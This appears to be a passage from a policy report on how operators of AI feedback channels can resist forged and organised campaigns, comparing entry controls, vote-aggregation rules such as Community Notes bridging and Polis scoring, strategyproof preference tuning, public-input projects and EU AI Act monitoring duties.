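Many responses that look suspicious may come from people who have started writing with AI. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects the 84 cases mentioned earlier, in which someone attributed a surge in the number or complexity of submissions to AI. The cases come from 11 of the 12 countries searched and include freedom of information requests in Australia, court claims in South Korea and public comments on an energy plan in Japan. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, received 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blamed AI-generated claims.

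People used AI to write text in 87% of cases, and the researchers found no clear sign of agents working through government websites on their own. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Most people seemed to be acting in good faith, but a few cases involved organised attempts to overwhelm a service, for example with requests to remove people from US voter rolls.

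Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these surges. They included a case only if an official or a reputable outside source had linked it to AI, and some of those sources may have been wrong. Only 25 cases have figures on volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The researchers used AI models to search for cases and a person to check them. The collection shows that officials in many places believe AI is increasing their workload, but not how common such surges are.

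It may also over-represent written submissions. Officials can often recognise AI-written text, but a short form that an AI agent has filled in looks the same as any other. Thumbs ratings contain even less information. If agents began rating answers for their users, the operator might notice only that the number of ratings had risen.

Governments had responded to the surge in just over half of the cases. In 21 cases they introduced their own AI tools, for example to sort public comments, and in 14 they made submitting harder. Schmitz and colleagues call this friction, which includes fees, limits on submissions and compulsory appointments. Friction is the fastest response because it usually needs little new technology. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some comments by IP address. Based on earlier surges, the researchers expect these measures to be enough in most cases, but they did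 not test how well any of them worked.

Friction also discourages poorer people, those less used to digital services, and others who already find it hard to deal with government. Schmitz and colleagues would prefer governments to prepare by redesigning services and adding identity checks, but this can take years. The operator of an AI feedback channel, by contrast, can usually change its form without new legislation.

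### Comparing entry controls

An operator can also try to stop forgeries before they enter the channel. The main controls differ in what they stop, whom they discourage and how much they reveal about participants.

| Control | What it stops | Whom it deters | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Simple programs | People with some disabilities, and anyone in a hurry | Often browser data, sometimes to an outside supplier |
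| Account | Unlimited votes by anonymous visitors | Occasional users, and people who want to stay anonymous | Usually an email address or phone number, and a link between all of a person's submissions |
| Rate limit | Large numbers from one account or address | People who share an address, and those with many faults to report | The account or IP address |
| Fee | Mass submissions on a small budget | Poor people, and anyone with little at stake | Payment details |
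| Digital identity | Invented people, and repeat submissions by real ones | People without documents, and those who fear reprisals | Often the person's legal name |
| Proof-of-personhood credential | One person posing as many | People who cannot or will not enrol | Ideally, only that the holder is a distinct person |

CAPTCHAs are easy to add but are becoming less effective. Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that they no longer reliably distinguish people from programs. A CAPTCHA might still have stopped a basic script like the one that may have flooded the vaping consultation. Maani and Gilmore think CAPTCHAs and limits on submissions from each IP address could make such attacks harder, but people would still have an incentive to mount them.

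Rate limits force a forger to obtain more accounts or IP addresses. With a limit of ten responses a day from each address, whoever sent the suspected bot responses about vaping would have needed at least 163 addresses to send them over eight weeks. That would be an obstacle for a casual forger but probably not for a well-funded campaign. The same limit would allow only ten responses a day from a university whose 5,000 students shared one address. Limiting responses per account is fairer to people who share a connection, but it hinders forgers only if accounts are hard to create in bulk.

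Fees are likely to deter genuine users more than well-funded campaigns. Broadband for America spent about 49 cents on each fake comment, so a one-dollar fee per comment would have tripled its costs to roughly $12.7 million. An industry with billions at stake could afford that, but hardly anyone would pay a dollar to report that a chatbot's answer was too long.

A digital identity is an official way to prove online who you are. Schmitz and colleagues recommend it for the services most exposed to surges, because it lets an agency automatically enforce a limit for each person. It would also have made the lead generators' fraud much harder, since they had people's names and addresses but not the means to log in as them. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, but quality varies greatly. A developer with users worldwide would have to accept many different systems or exclude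 people whose country has none.

An identity check may also silence people whose reports matter most. An employee whose manager uses an AI system to monitor staff may not want to give their name to the company that sells it. A migrant may avoid any form that could connect them to the authorities. Some AI companies also store ratings together with whole conversations, so an identity check there would attach legal names to very private material.

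Proof-of-personhood credentials are meant to let a website limit each person to one vote without learning who they are. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who has not already enrolled, perhaps with an official document or a biometric scan, and gives them a digital credential. The person can then use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without showing which one. In some designs the site also receives a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit but can't be matched with the person's pseudonyms on other sites, so the operator can count one vote for each pseudonym.

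The system relies on the issuer to enrol each person only once, because anyone enrolled twice gets two votes. If several issuers don't compare their records, one person may collect a credential from each. People can also sell or lend their credentials, or let an AI agent use them. Someone who lives far from an enrolment point or refuses a biometric scan may not get a credential. The privacy protection could also fail if the operator records IP addresses or if people reveal who they are in what they write.

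Any of these controls can create participation bias if it discourages one side more than the other. In a hypothetical vote on whether the invented assistant's answers should be shorter, 100,000 honest people would take part, evenly split. Of those in favour, 20,000 feel strongly, compared with 10,000 of those against. The operator then adds a login page, and half of the people with mild views give up, but only a tenth of those with strong views do. The result is 33,000 votes for shorter answers and 29,000 against, or 53.2% in favour. Without the login page, it would take about 6,900 forged votes for shorter answers to distort the result that much, so the page does more harm than good if it keeps out fewer forgeries than that.

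Controls should be stricter when the operator counts submissions than when it reads them. An operator can check a report that an assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine just as easily whether a doctor, a stranger or a program sent it. A complaint portal can therefore accept anonymous reports and use light rate limits to keep the volume manageable. Forgeries do more damage to a vote, because each one counts as a person. If a vote will decide something important and the operator can't use a reference panel instead, a personhood or identity check may be justified even though it excludes some people.

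Thumbs ratings fall between these two cases. Most chatbot users already have accounts, so developers can limit how many ratings from each account are used in a training run without asking for more information. A user with a lot to report could still submit every rating, and engineers could still read them all to find faults.

None of these controls stops real people who organise. Broadband for America hired its contractors to recruit real supporters. If the contractors had done so, each recruit could have solved a CAPTCHA, logged in, proved their identity and sent one comment. The FCC would then have received campaign responses, with no forgeries to remove.

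## Choosing a rule for combining feedback

After an operator removes the forged votes it can find, it still has to combine many real people's votes into one result. The rule it chooses determines how far an organised minority can move that result.

### Totals, means and medians

A plain total, such as a count of upvotes, is the easiest result to shift. If two feature requests have 600 and 500 upvotes, 101 campaigners can reverse their order, even if most users want neither. A mean also counts people who disagree, but campaigners can shift it further by giving extreme answers.

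Suppose a developer asks 100 users how cautious its assistant should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ten answer 4, 20 answer 5, 40 answer 6, 20 answer 7 and ten answer 8. The mean and the median (the middle answer when all the answers are in order) are both 6. A campaign then asks its members to answer 0. The trimmed mean in the table is the average after leaving out the lowest and highest 10% of answers.

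| Campaigners answering 0 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 60 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 110 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0 |

Twenty campaigners lower the mean by one point but don't change the median. With either 20 or 60 campaigners, the median would be the same if they all answered 5 instead of 0, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. But once they outnumber everyone else, they can set the median to whatever they choose. Trimming helps less here because the 20 campaigners give a sixth of all the answers, and the operator removes only the lowest tenth. Trimming also discards sincere answers from people with unusual needs.

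The median can fail much sooner if opinion is divided. Suppose 51 people answer 2 and 49 answer 9, so the median is 2. If three more people answer 9, the median jumps to 9, while the mean only rises from 5.4 to 5.5. On a yes-or-no question, the median is the answer with more votes, so it gives no protection. The 10,000 extra votes that tied the invented poll on shorter answers would also produce a tie under a median.

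### Caps and equal weight for groups

A cap limits how much one person can contribute. In the earlier example of 200 comments from 100 people, the busiest person sent 65. If the operator counts at most five comments from anyone, that person's share falls from 32.5% (65 of 200) to 3.6% (5 of 140). A cap works only if identity checks or other entry controls stop people from opening extra accounts, and it does not limit a campaign whose members each contribute once.

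Some caps even help such campaigns. An operator might give each person a total weight of one vote, so that someone who votes on 50 proposals has a fiftieth of a vote on each. Campaign members who vote on only one proposal then give it a full vote, so 100 of them count as much as 5,000 people who voted on all 50. A separate cap for each proposal avoids this problem.

An operator can also give population groups equal weight, rather than weighting them by size to estimate what the whole population thinks. Equal weight is meant to stop large groups from outvoting small ones on every question, but it makes the smallest group a tempting target for capture.

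Suppose 100,000 people in ten language groups vote on a proposal, every group is evenly split, and the smallest group has 200 voters. If each group's result has equal weight, 200 campaigners who join the smallest group and vote in favour would raise its support to 75% and the overall result to 52.5%. With a plain count of votes, the same shift would take about 5,260 campaigners. Equal weighting is therefore safest when the operator can confirm who belongs to each group or draws each group's voters at random.

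### How Community Notes scores a note

A bridging rule rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other. The largest example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write short notes correcting or adding context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the system, which Meta also uses. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software predicts each rating with the formula

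predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

*μ* is a constant for the whole system, and *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is. *i*ₙ is the note's general score. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which are positive on one side of the main disagreement and negative on the other. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side, so it accounts for people's tendency to like notes from their own side. The software works out all these numbers from the ratings, without anyone entering a person's politics. It looks for the values that make the predictions as accurate as possible while keeping the values themselves from becoming too large.

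X shows a note to the public only if its general score is above a threshold, typically 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The software penalises large general scores five times as heavily as large viewpoints, so it tends to attribute approval to a shared viewpoint where possible.

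A simplified example shows why volume alone doesn't help. Suppose 90 raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 find a note helpful (a rating of 1), and ten with a viewpoint of +0.5 don't (a rating of 0). If we ignore the penalties and assume that all the raters are of average generosity, *μ* and *i*ᵤ add up to about 0.34, and scoring the note amounts to fitting a straight line to the ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The line falls from 1 at −0.5 to 0 at +0.5, so it passes through 0.5 at the neutral viewpoint. Subtracting 0.34 leaves a general score of 0.16, and the note stays hidden even though 90% of raters found it helpful. Another 900 supporters with the same viewpoint wouldn't move the line. But if the average rating were 0.8 on both sides, the line would be flat, the score would be 0.46, and X could show the note.

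Under a bridging rule, a one-sided campaign can't promote a note by itself, but it can still hide one. Suppose 50 raters on each side find a note helpful, which gives it a score of 0.66. If 60 more people with a viewpoint of +0.5 rate it unhelpful, the average on their side drops to 0.45 and the score drops to 0.39. The note disappears, although 100 of its 160 raters found it helpful.

### How Polis scores a statement

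Polis is open-source software for public discussions in which people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. It groups people who vote alike and calculates a score called group-informed consensus by multiplying the approval rates within the groups:

score = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₘ

Here *a*₁ is the share of the first group that agrees, and *m* is the number of groups. To avoid drawing strong conclusions from a few votes, Polis adds one to the number who agree and two to the number who voted. If three people in a group have voted and all agree, their approval counts as 80% instead of 100%.

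Suppose one group has 90% of the participants and another has 10%. A proposal approved by 80% of the large group and 20% of the small one has 74% support overall, but its score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A proposal approved by 60% of each group has 60% support overall, but it ranks higher because its score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

If there are 10,000 participants, the small group has 1,000. A campaign could raise the 74% proposal's score to 0.36 by adding about 455 new supporters who vote like the small group on other statements, so that Polis places them there. Blocking a proposal can be easier. If 500 opponents of the 60% proposal join the small group, its approval there falls to 40% and its score to 0.24. If the opponents instead vote so differently from everyone else that Polis puts them in a third group, that group's approval is close to zero, and so is the score. When a score drops, the operator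 should check whether opinion changed or the groups did.

### Who writes and rates the notes

X releases its notes, ratings and code, so researchers can see how a bridging rule performs in a channel that never closes. Selvam and colleagues found that X was showing 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025 on posts, while 88% were still waiting for enough agreement. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) put the share shown at 10.85% in June 2026, after excluding notes and raters with very few ratings. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) calculated that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post, by which time most readers have probably moved on.

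Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the most active 10% of volunteer writers on X's Community Notes produced 58% of all notes, with a Gini coefficient of 0.68. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the top 1% of writers produced 36% of notes rated helpful since the start of 2024.

Writing many notes doesn't guarantee publication. Fortune (2025) reported that the most prolific English-language contributor was a bot-like account that had submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, of which 3.1% were published. But later AI writers have been much more successful. X began accepting notes from automated accounts in July 2025, and the online publication Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. People still rate these notes, but a few accounts now have great influence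 over which posts receive one.

Most ratings also come from a small minority of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found a Gini coefficient of 0.72 for ratings. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that 20% of raters gave about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters were also the most politically polarised. They then reran X's code without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters, and 4,587 (3%) of the 152,565 notes that had been visible lost that status.

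Those ten people may have been doing careful work, so this is evidence that they had influence but not that they manipulated the results. Nudo and colleagues suggest capping each person's activity or giving very active raters less weight. X already has a milder safeguard. It recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters and requires more ratings if that score is too low. A strict cap would reduce the influence of regular raters but could leave even more notes waiting.

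### Can a group suppress or promote notes?

Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes should be published. When 20% of raters deliberately marked down helpful notes from one side, nearly all of those notes went unpublished, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If raters were polarised and tended to rate notes from only one side, as few as 5% of raters doing this could have almost the same effect.

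Five percent of a million raters is 50,000 people. A campaign against one note might need fewer, because it could concentrate its members there, while the simulated saboteurs were spread across all the notes. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by a journalism magazine, describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note, which corrected one of the channel owner's posts on X, lost its helpful status after about 24 hours. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, although notes can also lose their status as ordinary ratings arrive. CJR found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another.

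Even with no saboteurs, Truong and colleagues found that around 40% or more of helpful notes typically went unpublished. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, the figure was 1.3%. The notes and raters in that test also varied less, but the contrast suggests that a shortage of ratings causes much of the problem. Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar effect in real data on language communities, where X published 7.76% of notes in Greek, but the rate rose to 11.68% after they adjusted for how few ratings those notes received. An operator with a small channel should expect a bridging rule to leave many good proposals undecided.

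To promote a note, a group needs accounts that appear to disagree with each other. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, simulated accounts that built up contrasting rating histories and then all supported the same note. Fewer than ten such ratings per note could push up to 10.7% of recent notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The method could not promote any note with a score below −0.05, so it works best on notes that already have some support. They estimated the cost at about $30 per note, mostly for phone numbers to verify ten accounts.

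That estimate covers only the central formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. After the study, X added a check that recalculates a note's score using only the ratings it requested from contributors. If the new score differs too much from the original, the note stays hidden. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. An AI developer could add the same check to a comment form by asking random users to vote on the leading proposals.

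### Bland proposals and justified majorities

One objection to bridging is that it favours proposals nobody minds. "The assistant should be accurate" might win 98% approval in both Polis groups and so score 0.96, far above any proposal that settles a real dispute. Community Notes' record gives this objection some support. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, argues that the system often leaves "the most consequential falsehoods under-addressed".

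An operator can avoid part of this problem by comparing only proposals that answer the same question. For example, it wouldn't compare a proposal about when an assistant should refuse to write an eviction letter with a general statement about accuracy. The operator can also publish a separate list of proposals that divide people, so that difficult subjects stay on its agenda. Neither step makes agreement on those subjects more likely.

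Bridging can also override a majority that is right. Suppose the large group in the Polis example consists of tenants and the small one of landlords, and the proposal with 74% support would stop the assistant from drafting threats of illegal eviction. Bridging ranks it below the proposal that 60% of each group can accept, which might only require the letters to be polite. If proposals with low scores are not adopted, the people who benefit from the current rule can block changes to it.

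Defenders of bridging can reply that majorities also impose serious harm for small gains, as in the earlier case of 2,000 professionals who would each lose $2,000 so that millions of users could save 20 cents each. A bridging score would draw attention to that harm if the professionals formed their own group. But the score depends only on who approves, so it can't distinguish professionals defending their livelihoods from landlords defending illegal threats. It is better to treat a low score as a reason to examine the objections than as a rejection. Some protections, such as a ban on helping people break the law, shouldn't depend on a vote.

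The operator must also decide which disagreements matter. Community Notes places everyone on a single line that roughly matches the political left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second, largely separate division that they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that caused little political disagreement, the published share fell from 71.5% to 11.7% as disagreement on this second line increased. Requiring agreement on both lines would be stricter than the current rule, while accepting agreement on either would be looser. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra lines might capture differences in taste, such as liking humour, instead of serious disagreements. For an AI assistant, the important division might be between experts and beginners, or between people who use a system and people it affects.

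Bridging also needs many people to judge the same thing. Usually only one person sees a particular chatbot answer, so an operator can't apply these formulas directly to thumbs ratings. The formulas are better suited to a standing comment form where people vote on each other's proposals.

| Rule | What an organised minority can do | Where the rule fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Plain total | Add one vote per member, or more if there is no cap | Listing faults for staff to check |
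| Mean | Move it further by giving extreme answers | Answers from a random sample |
| Trimmed mean | Move it substantially once the group exceeds the trimmed share | Scales that attract a few careless answers |
| Median | Move it very little if most answers are close, but a lot if opinion is split | Choosing a level on a scale |
| Cap per person | Add one capped contribution per member | Most counts, alongside another rule |
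| Equal weight by group | Take over the smallest group | Groups with confirmed membership |
| Bridging rule | Block popular proposals, but promote one only with support from several sides | Choosing between rival proposals |

### Why preference tuning rewards exaggeration

In training, the operator uses ratings to shape a model's behaviour rather than to produce a tally, and raters can gain by misrepresenting how much they care. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, one who cares only about brevity and one who cares only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If training aims for the highest total satisfaction, A wins with 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, against 0.75 for B.

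Now the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. A appears to give that rater 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie can also work when the rule aims to satisfy the least satisfied rater.

Raters can exaggerate a preference without stating a number. Preference tuning often infers the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses one kind of answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who values one answer 1 point more than another should choose it about 73% of the time. If they instead choose it 95% of the time, the software will infer a gap of about 3 points. Standard preference tuning also resembles the Borda count, a voting system that awards points according to how highly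 each voter ranks an option, and in which voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

A strategyproof method is one in which no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* raters, such a method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total satisfaction in some cases. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners and no random choices must always follow the same voter. Allowing random choices doesn't remove the 1/*k* limit.

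Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice would give a total satisfaction of 9.9. A method that always follows one rater would choose that rater's favourite, for a total of about 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues partly avoid this limit by assuming that training can adjust each quality of the answers independently. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality, and takes the median across raters instead of the mean. Suppose a third rater joins the two in the example and gives warmth a weight of 0.5. The three honest weights are then 0, 0.5 and 1, with a median of 0.5. If the first rater lies and reports −1, the median is still 0.5. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method considers the range of weights that fit each person's ratings,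 and chooses the behaviour that does best in the worst case within that range.

The result is only approximately strategyproof. The limit on how much one rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of qualities and *n* is the number of ratings from each person. Four times as many ratings per person would halve that limit. The guarantee covers only one rater lying at a time, so it doesn't rule out gains for a coordinated group.

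The method also gives up some accuracy. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, its shortfall from the best possible average satisfaction is at most about

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

The √(*d*/*k*) term in the limit is the loss from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The *k*√(*d*/*n*) term comes from errors in estimating what each rater wants, and it grows with the number of raters. If the operator quadruples the number of raters, it needs 16 times as many ratings from each of them to keep the second term the same.

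A median can also fail to reflect a minority's strong need. If 90 of 100 raters give no weight to whether answers work with a screen reader, the median weight is zero, however much the other ten depend on it. A mean would reflect their need, but would also let them exaggerate it.

These results are proved for a simplified model that ordinary thumbs ratings fit poorly. In the Google study described earlier, 372 developers left about 200 ratings in nine weeks, far too few to estimate what each person values. The method is more practical for a recruited panel whose members each compare hundreds of answers. Even then, the operator would have to check separately for needs that a median leaves out.

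## Setting what feedback may change and auditing the channel

Besides choosing a rule for combining feedback, an operator has to decide how much authority to give the result. The operator can treat it as a warning, as one input to a decision or as the decision itself. An organised group gains more from controlling a channel with more authority, so that channel should have stronger safeguards.

### Alarms, advice and decisions

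When a channel is used only to raise alarms, a report starts an investigation but changes nothing by itself. Staff can check a warning about a dangerous dose of a medicine no matter who sent it. A false report wastes some staff time, but losing a real one could put patients at risk, so reporting should be easy even if some forgeries get in.

When a feedback channel informs a decision, staff weigh its results against other evidence and remain responsible for the choice. This lets them set aside distorted results, but also results they dislike. To make unwelcome results harder to dismiss, the operator can announce beforehand what evidence would change its plans and publish the reasons for its decision afterwards.

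When participants make the decision through a channel, the operator has to carry out whichever option wins. This suits minor choices that are easy to reverse, such as which of two small features to build first.

How much harm a bad decision does depends partly on whether people can opt out of it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's public document on model behaviour separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, such as tone and style, which they can. If a biased vote makes an assistant too brief, a user can ask it for more detail. But nobody can opt out of a biased hard rule, and a tenant can't change even the default settings on a landlord's assistant.

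| Subject | What feedback may do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Faults and dangerous answers | Raise an alarm | Easy reporting, light rate limits, staff who check each claim |
| Minor, reversible choices | Decide | One vote per account, an announced closing date for each choice |
| Default style | Inform | Reference panel, staged release, a setting that lets users opt out |
| Rules on contested subjects | Inform, with a published reply | Panel that includes affected non-users, separate counts for campaigns, time for discussion |
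| Protections against serious harm | Raise an alarm, but not weaken the rule by vote | Expert and legal review |

Contested subjects need discussion because a panel member may answer in seconds without hearing the best objection. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe citizens' assemblies, which typically bring 50 to 200 people together to deliberate. A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so an assembly is better for gathering arguments than for measuring how many people hold each view. The paper also describes online platforms that limit how often people comment, or make them consider other people's views first, so that a few busy users can't dominate.

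Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI could extend this kind of discussion to thousands of people by summarising and moderating what they write. They warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. An AI developer that used its own model would have a further problem, because the model would be summarising complaints about itself.

### How developers have taken public input

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested whether the public could write the principles used to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults took part, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The team excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI because such participants had caused problems in a pilot. This may have removed many people, since a March 2023 survey found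 that 42% of Americans had not heard of ChatGPT.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, the discussion software described earlier, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and wrote 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant or hateful, which left 275. They then selected the statements with the highest group-informed consensus scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution (its list of training principles). The lowest accepted score was 0.723, which, with two opinion groups, required about 85% approval in each.

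The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the concepts in the two sets overlapped, but the public's principles emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The public model showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two scored nearly the same in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

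This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence of public control, because the researchers chose the example statements, the cut-off and the final wording. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, which is often where people disagree.

OpenAI tried a different method, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and about a third of whom lived in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained each ranking. OpenAI then asked one of its reasoning models to rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, the document that separates hard rules from defaults.

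The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50%. Participants never reviewed the Model Spec, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of people approved of it. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

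OpenAI looked for patterns in the disagreements and turned them into proposed changes. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted some of them, including new guidance on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the proposals it did not adopt concerned erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular groups. OpenAI's staff made the final decisions and didn't ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

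There was a reasonable case for leaving the final decision to staff. OpenAI's reviewers considered the risk of a campaign sending out a million versions of a political message, which someone judging a single message can't see. But giving staff the final decision would also let a company reject any result that threatened its business. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change the rules that rank highest in its hierarchy. That makes those rules difficult to capture, but it also gives the public the least influence over rules that individual users can't opt out of.

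OpenAI also accepts written comments on the Model Spec through feedback forms, which are closer to a standing comment form than the 2022 contest was. In its 2026 account, OpenAI says it has made many changes based on public feedback, but it lists the forms alongside public critiques and organised efforts to gather opinion, so it is hard to tell how much influence people who chose to write in have had. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

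| Project | Who took part | What they did | What changed | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Wrote statements and voted on them | The principles of an experimental model | The researchers |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked answers and gave reasons | Parts of the Model Spec | OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI's feedback forms, described in 2026 | Anyone who chooses to write | Comment on the rules | Contributes to updates | OpenAI staff |

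These projects show that developers can recruit about a thousand people for a question they care about, which is enough for a useful reference panel. They don't show how large an open channel's participation bias is, because neither chosen sample answered the same questions as people using an open channel.

### What the EU's monitoring duty requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services, to monitor them after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The effort can be proportionate to the risk. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because many people use it, so most of the rating buttons discussed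 so far fall outside this duty.

Article 72 doesn't require the people who supply the data to be representative. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could collect all its monitoring data from recruiters, who see the ranking and can report faults. Rejected applicants may have the most serious complaints, but the article doesn't require the company to ask them.

Stricter rules apply if feedback becomes training data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must be "sufficiently representative", including of the people on whom the provider intends it to be used. The Commission's *Article 15* page adds that if a system keeps learning after release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs. They must also guard against data poisoning where appropriate. A provider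 that trains a high-risk system on recruiters' ratings therefore appears to have duties that it would not have if it only read the ratings.

The Digital Omnibus amendments, which came into force on 27 July 2026, let providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows this only if other data won't work, and requires safeguards such as pseudonyms and eventual deletion. Such data could help an operator compare the people who give feedback with the people a system affects. The amendment explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

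Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the main high-risk obligations in areas such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the monitoring duty as having applied to some AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. If that is right, some providers must already monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply to them.

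The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* shows that the original law required a binding template by February 2026. Frik and colleagues found no official standards for designing feedback mechanisms, so the Commission could fill a gap by using the guidance to ask providers to report whose experiences their data leaves out.

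### The audit cycle

An operator that checks its channel only when a result looks strange will miss distortions that look plausible, so it should check on a schedule. It might run a panel every month for a vote it acts on often and every three months for slower decisions, with an extra panel when a campaign begins.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. An operator who tested an error-free channel every month at the 95% confidence level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Investigating only gaps of more than three standard errors would reduce that chance to about 3%, but would also make real gaps harder to detect. With 1,000 panel answers and opinion close to evenly split, the true gap would have to be about 6 points for an 80% chance of detection.

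Most channels will differ from the panel even when nobody is manipulating them, so an operator should check whether the gap has changed as well as how large it is. A steady 5-point gap suggests ordinary participation bias, which the operator may be able to correct. A jump from 5 points to 14 suggests that different people are taking part.

**Limits on change.** The operator can limit how far feedback moves the system in a given period, for example by letting it shorten default answers by at most 5% a month. A one-month campaign could then do little damage, but a campaign that won every month for a year could reduce a 300-word answer to 162 words. The operator also needs to limit the total change since the last panel that supported it. The limits should apply to calendar time, because a 1% limit on each version would allow a 28% reduction in a week at Cursor's pace of one release every five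 hours.

An operator that trains a model on feedback should limit how much the model's behaviour can change, as well as how much weight the ratings carry. For example, it might require a review if the refusal rate on medical questions changes by more than two percentage points, even if there were few ratings.

Votes should expire when the thing they judged has changed. But deleting them too quickly helps persistent campaigners, because casual voters' opinions disappear when they stop voting. In the earlier campaign example, pooling every weekly tally put the campaign's option at 53% by week 12. Counting only the last four weeks would raise that to 58%. Counting only each person's latest vote over a longer period gives persistent campaigners less of an advantage.

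The operator can delay the full release of a new default by first giving it to a random 5% of users for two weeks. It can then ask random samples of both groups whether they like the answers and about specific problems, such as missing information. It should keep the old version ready to restore. It should also keep a copy of the training data from before the change, because it might otherwise train the next model on ratings of the faulty version. It should release fixes for dangerous faults to everyone without this delay.

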